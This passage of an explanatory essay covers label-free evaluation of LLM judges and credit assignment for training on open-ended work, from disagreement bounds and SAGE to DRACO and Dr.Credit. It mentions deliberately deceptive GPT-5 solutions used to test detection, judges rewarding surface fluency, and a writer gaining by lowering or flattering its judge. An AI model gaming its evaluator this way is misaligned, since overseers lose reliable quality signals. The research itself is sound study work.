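*RecurSE* used verified labels to choose its best judge, and DeepSeek's verifier started from mathematicians' scores. Many tasks have no such labels or scores. A developer can still compare judges with each other, ask one judge the same question twice, or look for contradictions among its verdicts. These comparisons can prove that at least one verdict is wrong. Two recent papers offer proofs that, under certain assumptions, they can also make a judge more accurate.

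### What a disagreement proves

Suppose two judges give yes-or-no grades to the same 10 items and disagree on 4 of them. Exactly one judge is right on each of those 4 items, and both are right or both are wrong on each of the other 6. Together they have between 4 and 16 correct grades out of 20, so their average accuracy is between 20% and 80%. If they agree on all 10 items, their average accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

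In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this asymmetry to build a system for evaluating judges. If two judges disagree on a share d of the items, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2, and it reaches that ceiling only if they are right every time they agree. With more judges, the ceiling is calculated by assuming that the largest group of agreeing judges is right on every item, so this method cannot detect a mistaken majority.

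The same reasoning applies to people. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, human experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. Whatever the correct verdicts are, a typical pair of these experts can't average more than 90% accuracy.

Judges often have different accuracies on different labels, and their totals constrain those too. Suppose a judge calls 4 of 10 items good and 6 bad. Could it have been right about 3 of the "good" items and 1 of the "bad" ones, if 7 items are really good? It could not, because 5 of the items it called bad would then be good, which makes 8 good items in all. The general rule is

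truly good items = items rightly called good + items wrongly called bad

Before anyone sees the grades, the number of good items and the numbers of correct grades of each kind can combine in 286 ways. Of these, 35 satisfy this equation.

### An alarm that needs no answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel uses these equations to build an alarm. A developer chooses a minimum accuracy that every judge should reach on every label, then follows these steps.

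1. Assume some number of items for each true label.
2. Find every number of correct grades that fits each judge's totals under that assumption.
3. Check whether all the judges could meet the minimum at once.
4. Repeat this for every other possible answer key, and raise the alarm only if none of them lets all the judges pass.

This is a linear programme, a search among whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in a companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, that such an alarm has no false positives. If it goes off, at least one judge has fallen short, provided that a correct answer key exists for the test.

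The demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was the majority vote of the benchmark's own authors.

| Grader | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these totals trigger the alarm for any minimum above 46%, but that figure appears to be wrong. The first answer could really have been better in 6 cases and the second in 15, with 4 ties. The authors could then have been right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4 ties. Both graders would be at least two-thirds accurate on every label, so the alarm should stay off for any minimum below that. This answer key also fits the item-by-item agreements that Corrada-Emmanuel lists in the companion paper.

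The corrected alarm would miss a real failure here. GPT-4 agreed with a majority vote of human experts on at most one of the seven ties, far below a minimum of 50%.

Comparing two judges' grades item by item can reveal more than comparing their totals. Two judges might each call 10 of 20 comparisons a win for the first answer and 10 a tie, yet never give the same comparison the same grade. Their totals match, but at most one judge can be right about each comparison, so their average accuracy can't exceed 50%.

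Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, detect judges who agree on a wrong answer, or establish that the test is valid. If human experts supply an answer key, the method treats it as one more set of grades that might be wrong.

The papers also discuss what they call "infinite monitoring chains", in which every judge needs another judge. The work at the bottom of a chain may be an essay with countless possible versions, but the judge above it often only picks the better of two essays. These equations apply to the verdicts, and to any later verdicts of the same kind, but not to the essays.

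### SAGE and the order of the answers

A single judge can also contradict itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test that scores judges without human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, for 30 verdicts per question, and may call a tie.

The first score is the share of pairs on which the verdict depends on the order of the two answers. The second measures violations of transitivity, the rule that if answer A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. It is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. In the easy version of SAGE, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the differences are finer.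 The table shows four of the 13 judges.

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs, easy | Order-dependent pairs, hard | Changes needed per question, hard | Changes that order effects alone require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 7.76 | 6.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |

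These failure rates are high, especially for the fine distinctions that training often depends on. The paper's summary gives a rate of nearly a quarter for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but only Gemini's result matches that figure.

The last column multiplies the share of order-dependent pairs by 15, the total number of pairs, because each order-dependent pair needs at least one change. The result accounts for most of the second score, so SAGE has measured sensitivity to order much more than circular preferences. Order effects may also hide circular preferences, because when a judge gives conflicting verdicts on a pair, one change can settle it in whichever direction best fits the ranking.

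If quality is a single scale, true quality is transitive, so a set of verdicts that violates transitivity contains at least one error. SAGE's rule for ties is harder to justify. If a judge calls any difference under 5 points a tie, answers worth 70, 73 and 76 points produce two ties and a win for the third answer over the first. SAGE counts this as a violation, although each verdict is accurate to within the judge's 5-point margin.

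Feng and colleagues think that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, and they call this situational preference. When a judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair, order-dependence fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%.

### Whether stable judges are accurate judges

Feng and colleagues tested whether SAGE also predicts accuracy by comparing its scores with the 13 judges' error rates on two labelled benchmarks. The rank correlations were about 0.80 on LLMBar, which pairs a correct answer with one designed to look better, and 0.88 to 0.89 on RewardBench2. This is good evidence that SAGE can separate strong judges from weak ones. But the 13 models ranged from small or old ones to GPT-5-Chat, and general ability probably improves both stability and accuracy, as it may have done for the forecasters.

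The relation fails for some judges that are easy to construct. A judge that calls every pair a tie passes both of SAGE's tests perfectly. A judge that always prefers the longer answer also does, because an answer's length doesn't depend on the order of presentation and ranking by length never produces a cycle.

The judges ranked differently on another kind of consistency. Feng and colleagues had each judge score answers individually and checked whether the scores matched its choices between pairs. On hard questions, they matched 32.5% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most stable judge, and 40.3% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, the least stable.

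Twenty graduate students also completed part of the SAGE test, and their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Feng and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt human labels. However, different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the figures mix order effects with ordinary differences of opinion and aren't comparable with the rate at which one model contradicts itself.

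Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested a weaker kind of stability by giving judges identical input three times. The judges, two small open models called LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 responses from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same responses.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.275 | 0.340 |
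| Average distance from human ratings | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The judge that repeated its own scores more often was also further from the human ratings. On mathematics, LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of only 0.026 with those ratings. This doesn't contradict the SAGE results, because repeating an identical question reveals only random variation in a model's output. A model set to always give its most probable answer would repeat itself almost perfectly, however bad its judgment was. Swapping the order of two answers is a more demanding test, because it changes something that shouldn't affect the judgment.

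Tiwari's results come from an unusual setting. A very small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, wrote all the responses, and if their quality varied little, that would tend to lower the correlations. The human raters also agreed remarkably closely, with an average correlation of 0.967. Current judges could do much better or worse when assessing stronger responses.

### Agreement about the wrong things

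The two judges in Tiwari's study correlated more with each other (0.531) than with the human raters (0.275 and 0.340). If the judges shared only their response to the quality that people recognised, their correlation would be about 0.275 × 0.340, or 0.09. Their scores evidently had some other influence in common, and a developer who took the judges' agreement as a sign of reliability would have been rewarding that influence.

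In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) looked for such shared cues in stronger judges. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored writing by 32 language models on 100 tasks. Their average scores, which are enough for a leaderboard, ranked the 32 models almost identically, with rank correlations of about 0.99. But training uses scores for individual pieces of writing, and on those the correlation was only 0.72.

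One task was to write an investor pitch for an education company in China. A model proposed a for-profit school tutoring business and projected rapid growth. Claude gave the pitch 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, praising its formatting and confident figures. Neither mentioned that China had banned such businesses in 2021. Song and colleagues then had each judge write down relevant knowledge and its own likely biases before drawing up a rubric. Claude now gave the pitch 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The judges agreed less because two of them had noticed the problem.

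The new procedure reduced agreement in all ten comparisons that Song and colleagues report for two of the models. They conclude that much of the original agreement came from surface features such as fluency and formatting. The pitch supports this, but the overall drop could also have occurred because each judge wrote its own rubric, and judges with different criteria naturally give different scores. In a separate analysis, agreement between judges with fully independent rubrics was only about 0.24, and merely giving the judges the same five headings restored 62% of the total agreement. Much of the apparent consensus may therefore come from sharing a rubric's structure.

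### Moving a model to the nearest consistent one

Consistency can be used to correct a model as well as to test it. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) do this in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* and prove that the correction helps on average. They consider changes to a question that shouldn't affect the answer, such as putting a sentence into the passive. A model is coherent if it gives the same probabilities before and after the change. Their method replaces the original model with the closest coherent model, an operation called projection.

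For example, suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another, and both wordings are equally common. If we measure distance by squared difference, the nearest coherent model gives the answer 0.7 under both. The table shows the average squared error for three possible true probabilities.

| True probability | Error before | Error after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
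| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The improvement is always 0.04, the same as the average squared distance the two estimates moved. This is Pythagoras's theorem, with the truth, the original model and the corrected model as the corners of a right-angled triangle. Mohri and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the error falls by at least the distance between the original model and the corrected one. It holds for a family of distance measures that includes the one behind the logarithmic score.

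The guarantee holds for every row because projection moves the model closer to all coherent models, true or false. Projection therefore removes only the part of the error that shows up as inconsistency. A second projection changes nothing because the model is already coherent. Further improvement would require another rule about which questions share an answer.

The main theorem assumes the ideal model is coherent and belongs to the family of models the method chooses from. A weaker version allows the ideal model to be slightly incoherent. The family must also be convex, which means any blend of two permitted models is also permitted. Neural networks of a fixed design generally don't form a convex family. The paper is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show how closely ordinary training would approximate the projection.

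The improvement is also an average over both wordings, as ArbitrageForecaster's guarantee covered related forecasts together. In the second row, the estimate for the first wording starts exactly right and ends up wrong by 0.2.

This calculation uses no labels, but someone has to know that the two wordings have the same answer. In chess, the rules guarantee that swapping colours doesn't change a position's value. With two versions of an essay question, a person or another model has to decide whether the answer should be the same. If the versions actually deserve different answers, enforcing coherence can make the model worse.

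### Choosing answers that predict each other

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a much broader kind of coherence. Instead of requiring particular pairs of answers to match, they look for the whole set of answers that a starting model finds most probable together. The coherence of a set is

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

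In practice, the model answers all the questions, then repeatedly picks one and answers it again with the other questions and answers in view. This is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard way to explore combinations when there are too many to check one by one.

In their own example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest never use it and are evenly divided among four combinations (17.5% each), such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. The most coherent guess about a person is mayonnaise on both, which has the best chance of being entirely right. But 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, so guessing those two gets 35% of answers right on average, compared with 30% for mayonnaise.

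Internal coherence maximisation, which Jiaxin Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a similar objective. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, this method chooses labels so that each one is predictable from all the others, including later ones:

log₂ P(a₁ given the rest) + log₂ P(a₂ given the rest) + …

This small change can matter. If only 1% of people liked mayonnaise, but those people used it on everything, each mayonnaise answer would predict the other with certainty, and the pair would get a perfect score of 0, while mustard and ketchup would get −2. Mayonnaise would be ruled out under Qiu and colleagues' version, which includes the probability of the first answer. They note that philosophers have raised a related worry about circularity when beliefs support each other.

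Even so, they report that internal coherence maximisation has matched fine-tuning on correct labels. It requires a lot of computation, so it is limited to tasks with few possible answers, such as multiple choice.

### What the coherence theorems require

Qiu and colleagues' proofs concern a mixed method that uses some labelled questions. It chooses the set of answers with the highest accuracy on those questions, minus a penalty for incoherence. Let N be the number of labelled questions and B the number of bits the starting model needs to describe all the correct answers. An answer to which it gives a 50% chance takes one bit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting accuracy is at least

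1 − √[ (4B + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N ]

Suppose B is 100 and δ is 0.05. The formula guarantees 80% accuracy with 10,000 labels, 36% with 1,000, and nothing with fewer than about 410. So the anchor is explicit in this result. A good starting model makes B smaller, which reduces the number of labels needed, but not to zero.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is that the best starting model is the one whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available. However, the theorem covers only extremely unlikely outcomes. When B is 100, δ must be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. They call this a strong assumption and stress that the method with the best guaranteed minimum isn't necessarily the best in practice.

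They offer a conjecture and a heuristic argument for coherence optimisation with no labelled questions. They suggest that the pretrained model already reflects the examples it learned from, so maximising coherence alone may have nearly the same effect as fitting those examples directly.

Their paper also describes debate as an exact case of coherence optimisation. In that version, two copies of a model keep revising their arguments in response to each other, and no judge rules on the outcome. The result therefore doesn't cover debates whose value depends on a human verdict.

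### Experiments without correct answers

In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on grade-school mathematics. The method used no information about whether answers were right. Each run had 100 questions and 40 rounds of revision, and they repeated it with 100 random samples of questions. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% in the best configuration, and from about 30% to 40% on separate questions.

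Those gains were harder to keep. Accuracy peaked at 45.9% on average, but at very different rounds in different runs, so a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop. In early trials, the model's answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern that was coherent but inaccurate. The researchers reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the initial model. They also recommend stopping early if accuracy or readability declines, which requires a way to measure them.

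A second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, an even smaller model, to assess GPT-5's solutions to advanced mathematics problems. Some solutions were honest, and the researchers had asked GPT-5 to make others wrong but convincing. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it processed them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems did more to make each other predictable, so a score based on this shared predictability favoured the honest ones.

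This result is intriguing because a model of that size could hardly solve the problems itself. The comparison somewhat favors coherence, though, because the ordinary "judge" was just the probability of the text, and nobody asked the model whether a solution was correct. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not detect deception that arises naturally or through training. They also suggest that an adversary who made its answers plausible across many related contexts would in effect have to be truthful. That claim is too strong, because forecasts can be perfectly coherent and still false.

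### Pretraining as a source of facts

Qiu and colleagues agree that the useful information must come from somewhere, and they say it comes from pretraining. They argue that most falsehoods that agree with each other still conflict with what the model has read, and so have low coherence. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one set of answers.

Pretraining text contains many facts from outside the evaluators, including worked solutions, measurements and reports of events, so it is an anchor, though a weaker one than the result of a chess game. It also contains mistakes, and a widely repeated mistake can be more predictable than the correction.

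Suppose the answers to ten questions all depend on one fact, and a model gets seven of them right when it answers each separately. Making the answers consistent could correct the other three. Consistency can therefore raise accuracy without new information, by bringing a model's occasional errors into line with the answers it usually gives. But if the model starts with only three right, the same process could easily overturn those instead. Something like this may have happened in *RecurSE*, where rewarding a judge for agreeing with its own majority lowered its accuracy on the hard criteria.

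Another of Qiu and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They used different versions of Qwen3 to measure the coherence of eight chatbots' answers, then compared the results with the chatbots' ratings from human votes. As the Qwen3 models grew larger, the match improved most for versions with only pretraining and least for versions trained to please users. This is weak evidence because it covers only eight chatbots, but it suggests that the quality of a coherence score depends on what its starting model has learned.

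It also suggests where the approach could help judges. Claude and GPT-5.1 had learned about China's tutoring ban, since they considered it once the new procedure had them write down what they knew. Comparing their verdict on the pitch with their answers to questions about Chinese education policy might have exposed the contradiction. If China had passed the ban after their training data ended, the verdict and the answers could all have agreed even though the pitch still deserved a low score.

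## Why value over time breaks into steps and a verdict on open-ended work may not

The Bellman equation holds for rewards over time because they add up, because the state holds everything about the past that matters for the future, and because the same quantity, an expected total, appears on both sides. It is much less clear that the quality of an essay or a research plan has these properties. If it did, developers could check a verdict on half an essay against the verdict on the whole.

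### Preferences that break into steps

Economists faced a similar problem when they asked when someone can value a lifetime of consumption by combining this year's consumption with the value of everything after it. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) starts from a few simple postulates about preferences over an infinite future. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets them out, and two matter most here.

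- **Non-complementarity.** Which first year is better does not depend on the later years, and which future is better does not depend on the first year.
- **Stationarity.** If two plans have the same first year, we can drop that year, move the rest forward and still rank the plans the same way.

Under these postulates, the value of a whole plan depends on two numbers, the worth of the first year and the value of the rest. Koopmans also showed that his postulates imply impatience, a preference for earlier satisfaction, for broad classes of plans, so impatience need not be a separate assumption.

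The rule that combines the two numbers need not be addition. Someone might discount the future more heavily in years of high consumption, which gives V = r + γ(r) V′. Becker and Boyd survey this wider class, called recursive utility, and say that additive utility dominates economics because it is mathematically simple. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) shows that variable discounting and certain attitudes to risk both fit the recursive form.

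*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a sum of rewards can express preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. These preferences rank whole histories of what an agent observed and did, and lotteries over such histories.

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
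- **Independence.** If A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than the same flip between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the histories.

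The first four axioms are the standard ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and together they give every history a utility. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy these four and a fifth, temporal indifference, if and only if the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus a discount times the utility of the rest.

### Medians, weakest steps and other summaries

Many natural ways of scoring work don't split up like this. If a proof is only as good as its weakest step, its score is the minimum of its steps' scores. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can still compute a minimum one reward at a time, since the minimum of a sequence is the smaller of its first entry and the minimum of the rest. The same holds for the maximum, and for the average if one also keeps track of the length.

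Uncertainty complicates this. Suppose the step just written scores 5, and the weakest of the remaining steps will score 0 or 10 with equal probability. The proof will score 0 or 5, so its expected score is 2.5. Taking the minimum after averaging gives 5 instead, because the weakest remaining step has an expected score of 5. Tang and colleagues describe a 2006 method that made this mistake with maxima.

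Medians fail more completely. In the table, a draft can develop in two equally likely ways, each with three equally likely final verdicts. The median of an even number of verdicts is halfway between the middle two.

| | Verdicts after development 1 | Verdicts after development 2 | The two medians | Median of all six | The two means | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0, 0, 10 | 4, 10, 10 | 0 and 10 | 7 | 3.33 and 8 | 5.67 |
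| Draft B | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 10, 10 | 0 and 10 | 2 | 0 and 8 | 4 |

No rule can compute the overall median from the medians 0 and 10 alone, because it would have to return 7 for one draft and 2 for the other. The means combine exactly, because the overall mean is halfway between the other two means.

*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) calls a set of statistics Bellman closed if the set for a state can always be computed from the reward, the discount and the same set for the next states. The mean is closed by itself, but the variance is not. For example, two equally likely next states with certain outcomes each have zero variance, but their combined variance is 25 if the outcomes are 0 and 10, and zero if both are 5. The mean and variance together are closed.

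Rowland and colleagues prove that very few sets of statistics are closed. Their theorem covers statistics that are the expected value of some function of the discounted return. Any finite closed set of these must carry the same information as the moments up to some order, which are the expected return, the expected square of the return, the expected cube and so on. A median does not have this form, but *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that medians and other quantiles stay unclosed whatever further statistics one adds.

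Developers can still approximate a distribution by tracking many quantiles. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −10 and 10, and the bound from Rowland and colleagues on the average error with 200 quantiles is 3.2. This bound is loose, though they report that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice. They also found that when an algorithm fed its summary statistics back into the update as if they were possible returns, the two sides of the equation no longer represented the same quantity, and the estimates gradually lost all their spread.

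Choosing the best action is even harder than evaluating a fixed way of acting. Suppose a writer can steer development 1 towards verdicts of 0, 3, 3 or towards 2, 2, 10, while development 2 still leads to 4, 10, 10. The first option has the higher median for development 1, 3 against 2. But over both developments together, the first option gives a median of 3.5 and the second gives 7. A writer who picked the higher median at each point would therefore end up with the lower median overall.

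Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determined which summaries are safe to optimise step by step. For undiscounted totals, the only continuous ones are the mean and the exponential utilities, apart from rescalings that leave every ranking the same. An exponential utility has the form

(1/λ) log E[ exp(λZ) ]

where Z is the total reward and λ sets the attitude to risk. With λ = −0.1, an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth about 3.8 instead of 5. With a discount, even the exponential utilities lose the property. Evaluators that forecast averages are therefore in an unusually favourable position, and a developer who cares about typical or worst-case quality can't simply swap the average for something else.

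### An essay whose parts depend on each other

The examples so far took the final verdict as given and varied how to summarise it. A further difficulty with open-ended work is that the verdict itself may not be a sum over the work's parts. Suppose an essay's introduction raises one of two questions and its conclusion answers one of the same two.

| | Conclusion answers question 1 | Conclusion answers question 2 |
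|---|---|---|
| Introduction raises question 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Introduction raises question 2 | 3 | 9 |

If each part had its own score and the verdict were the sum of those scores, the verdicts on the two matching essays would add up to the same total as the verdicts on the two mismatched ones, since each pair uses every part exactly once. The totals are 18 and 6, so no scores for the separate parts can produce this table.

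The essay also violates temporal indifference. The first conclusion is better than the second after one introduction and worse after the other, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a ranking. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example with the same structure, in which an agent must take different actions in two states but can take them in either order.

Research plans have many such dependencies. The value of a larger sample depends on whether the planned test needs it, and a careful measurement is worth nothing if the analysis never uses it. Splitting the plan into subquestions doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to know how the answers combine. For other qualities, such as correct spelling or the accuracy of unrelated facts, adding up scores for the parts probably works fairly well. The difficulty is greatest for qualities like coherence and originality, which readers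 often care about most.

### The final verdict as the only reward

A good reply to all this is that the first four axioms are enough if the reward for a step may depend on the whole history, as Bowling and colleagues point out. The reward is then the utility of the history with the step minus the utility without it. These differences add up to the utility of the finished history, no matter how its parts interact.

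They warn that remembering an entire history may be impractical. For written work this is a smaller obstacle, because the draft is the history, and a language model reads all of it before it writes the next word. A simpler arrangement is to give no reward until the essay is finished and then pay the judge's score, with no discount. The expected verdict then satisfies

V(draft) = E[ V(draft with its next sentence) ]

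and V(finished essay) is the score. This is the relation between a judge and a later judge who has read more.

A draft's value depends on who will finish it. In the example, suppose the writer has raised question 1 in the introduction and writes a conclusion that answers it 80% of the time. The introduction is then worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. For a writer who chooses a conclusion at random, the same introduction is worth 6.

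This arrangement is already standard in training language models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a critic, a network that predicts a text's final score from the part written so far. A reward model, which is also a learned evaluator, supplies that score after the last word, and every earlier reward is zero.

Because nothing accumulates along the way, the restriction to moments disappears too. The expected value of any function of the final score obeys the equation, including the probability that an essay will score at least 8. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) applies such a function when it sorts a judge's scores from 1 to 100 into a few tiers, since the difference between 45 and 55 may mean little. A panel's median score can also be the final reward, because it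 is one number for each finished essay. Medians break the equation only when they are taken over the different ways an essay could end.

Developers gain a training signal for unfinished work. If a paragraph raises the expected verdict from 6 to 7.8, it deserves credit for 1.8 points, even if the essay later goes wrong. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) applies this idea to mathematics, where a program can verify answers. It trains a critic to predict from any point in a solution whether the final answer will be right, then freezes the critic and uses its forecasts as the reward, with no further verification. By the end of its training, the critic's forecasts explained about 55% of the variation in results.

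*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) instead has an untrained judge use a rubric to predict whether unfinished programming work will pass its tests. Ideally the prediction would equal the value function. But if a developer only wants to compare several attempts at the same task, an error that raises every score equally does no harm.

But the value of a partial solution is not the same as its correctness. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a critic's forecasts within solutions did not drop at an error that later led to a contradiction. A high forecast may still be reasonable there if the writer usually catches such errors. Either way, a high forecast for half a proof doesn't show that the half already written is correct.

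Putting the whole history into the state also leaves less evidence about each state's value. Many different chess games can reach the same position, and each of them provides evidence about that position's value. A long draft hardly ever occurs twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar drafts.

The larger limitation is that a critic trained on a judge's scores also learns to forecast the judge's mistakes. For a research plan, a developer can sometimes carry out the research after the verdict and use its result as the final reward. The panel's opinion of the plan then becomes an intermediate estimate, which the result can correct. An essay on a moral question has no later result to use this way.

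### Dividing a rubric's verdict among the steps

Recent systems have tried to get a signal for each step out of a judge's verdict without learning a value function. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps in which tasks take tens of steps. The model attempts each task six times. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, writes criteria based on the task and the attempts, marks each finished attempt on every criterion that applies, and cites the steps responsible. The score is

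(passes − failures) / (passes + failures)

Training compares this score with those of the other attempts and makes the better attempts more likely. Usually every word in an attempt gets the same push. *DRACO* instead gives most of the push in a good attempt to steps the judge cited for passed criteria, and most of the push in a bad attempt to steps it cited for failed ones. Suppose a good attempt has three equally long steps and an average push of 1 per word. If the criteria for which the judge cited each step passed 100%, 50% and 0% of the time, the words in those steps get pushes of 2, 1 and 0, which still average 1.

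Changes in a value function also add up to a fixed total, the final verdict minus the first forecast, but the true values determine each individual change as well. In *DRACO*, the total is correct whichever steps the judge cites, so checking it can't detect a mistaken citation.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The last column is a customer-service benchmark that played no part in the training.

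| Training signal | AppWorld, ordinary tasks | AppWorld, harder tasks | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| AppWorld's own tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric, same push for every step | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric, divided push | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| New criteria for each task, same push | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| New criteria for each task, divided push | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

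The full method beat training on AppWorld's own tests in every column, although its reward never used them. The result can be trusted because those tests measured success independently of the judge. The evidence for dividing the push is weaker. Dividing it raised all three scores with new criteria but lowered two of the three with a fixed rubric, and most of these differences are small.

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with long research reports, which are closer to essays. The reward for a report is its weighted average score on a rubric. This adds up over criteria, not over parts of the report, so a single criterion can still cover whether the conclusion fits the evidence. During the research, a judge also credits each web page the model opens for the support it adds on each criterion beyond the support already on record, so a page that only repeats known facts gets no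 credit, however good it is.

That record puts the relevant history into the state, and the credit resembles the difference in utility that Bowling and colleagues describe, except that the credits don't have to add up to the report's score. The model earns credit for useful evidence even if the report doesn't use it.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for the same model trained only on the final score, and it scored higher on all four. The benchmarks score reports on rubrics or similar ratings of quality, so the gain shows that the reports met such criteria better, but not whether the criteria captured what makes research good.

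*COS(M+O)S* (2025) comes nearer to learning values for unfinished creative work. It explores many continuations of a story, estimates the value of each next step, and trains the writing model on those estimates. Each doubling of the search raised estimated plot quality by about the same amount. But the system itself produces that estimate, and a search that maximises an evaluator's score will also favour continuations that the evaluator overrates.

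### When the standard moves

A value function assumes that a finished piece of work has one score. In *DRACO* it doesn't, because the method drops any criterion that all six attempts passed. Suppose an attempt passes eight of ten criteria. If the other five attempts pass everything, only the two criteria it failed remain, and its score is −1. If each of the eight criteria it passed is failed by at least one other attempt, all ten remain and its score is 0.6. Scoring this way is sensible for comparing attempts within a group, which is all that *DRACO* does with the scores. But a critic trained on them would have a target that depended on the other attempts.

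Standards also change during training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several methods that train the rubric writer or the judge along with the model being judged. If the standard becomes 2 points stricter while an essay is in progress, a forecast of 7 followed by a verdict of 5 looks like an error, though both may be right by the standard in use when each was given. Keeping the reward model fixed, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* recommends for this reason, avoids the problem but also preserves any faults the standard had at the start.

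One could instead make the standard part of the state. The equation would then hold again, and the last standard would decide the score. But if the work can influence the judge, a writer trained to maximise the expected verdict gains as much from lowering the standard as from meeting it. Some influence is welcome, since original work can teach readers to value something new, but the equation doesn't distinguish this from flattery.

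### Questions with no agreed answer

Contested questions strain completeness more than the other four axioms, though it looks the mildest of the five. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between two options from having no preference between them, and mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers consider incomparable. If two essays are equally good, correcting a spelling mistake in one should make it better than the other. But if one argues powerfully for justice and the other for mercy, neither may be better even after the correction, and a single score cannot represent that incomparability.

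If two judges apply different standards, one response is to keep a separate score for each. Each judge's expected verdict obeys its own Bellman equation, and a critic can forecast both. Any weighted average of the two also obeys a Bellman equation, so the equation doesn't help in choosing the weights.

A minimum standard can replace some of the weighing, but its form matters. Suppose a publisher wants the liveliest essays it can get, as long as their average accuracy score is not negative.

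| Essays | Liveliness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 |
| Daring | 8 | −1 |
| Scholarly | 5 | 1 |

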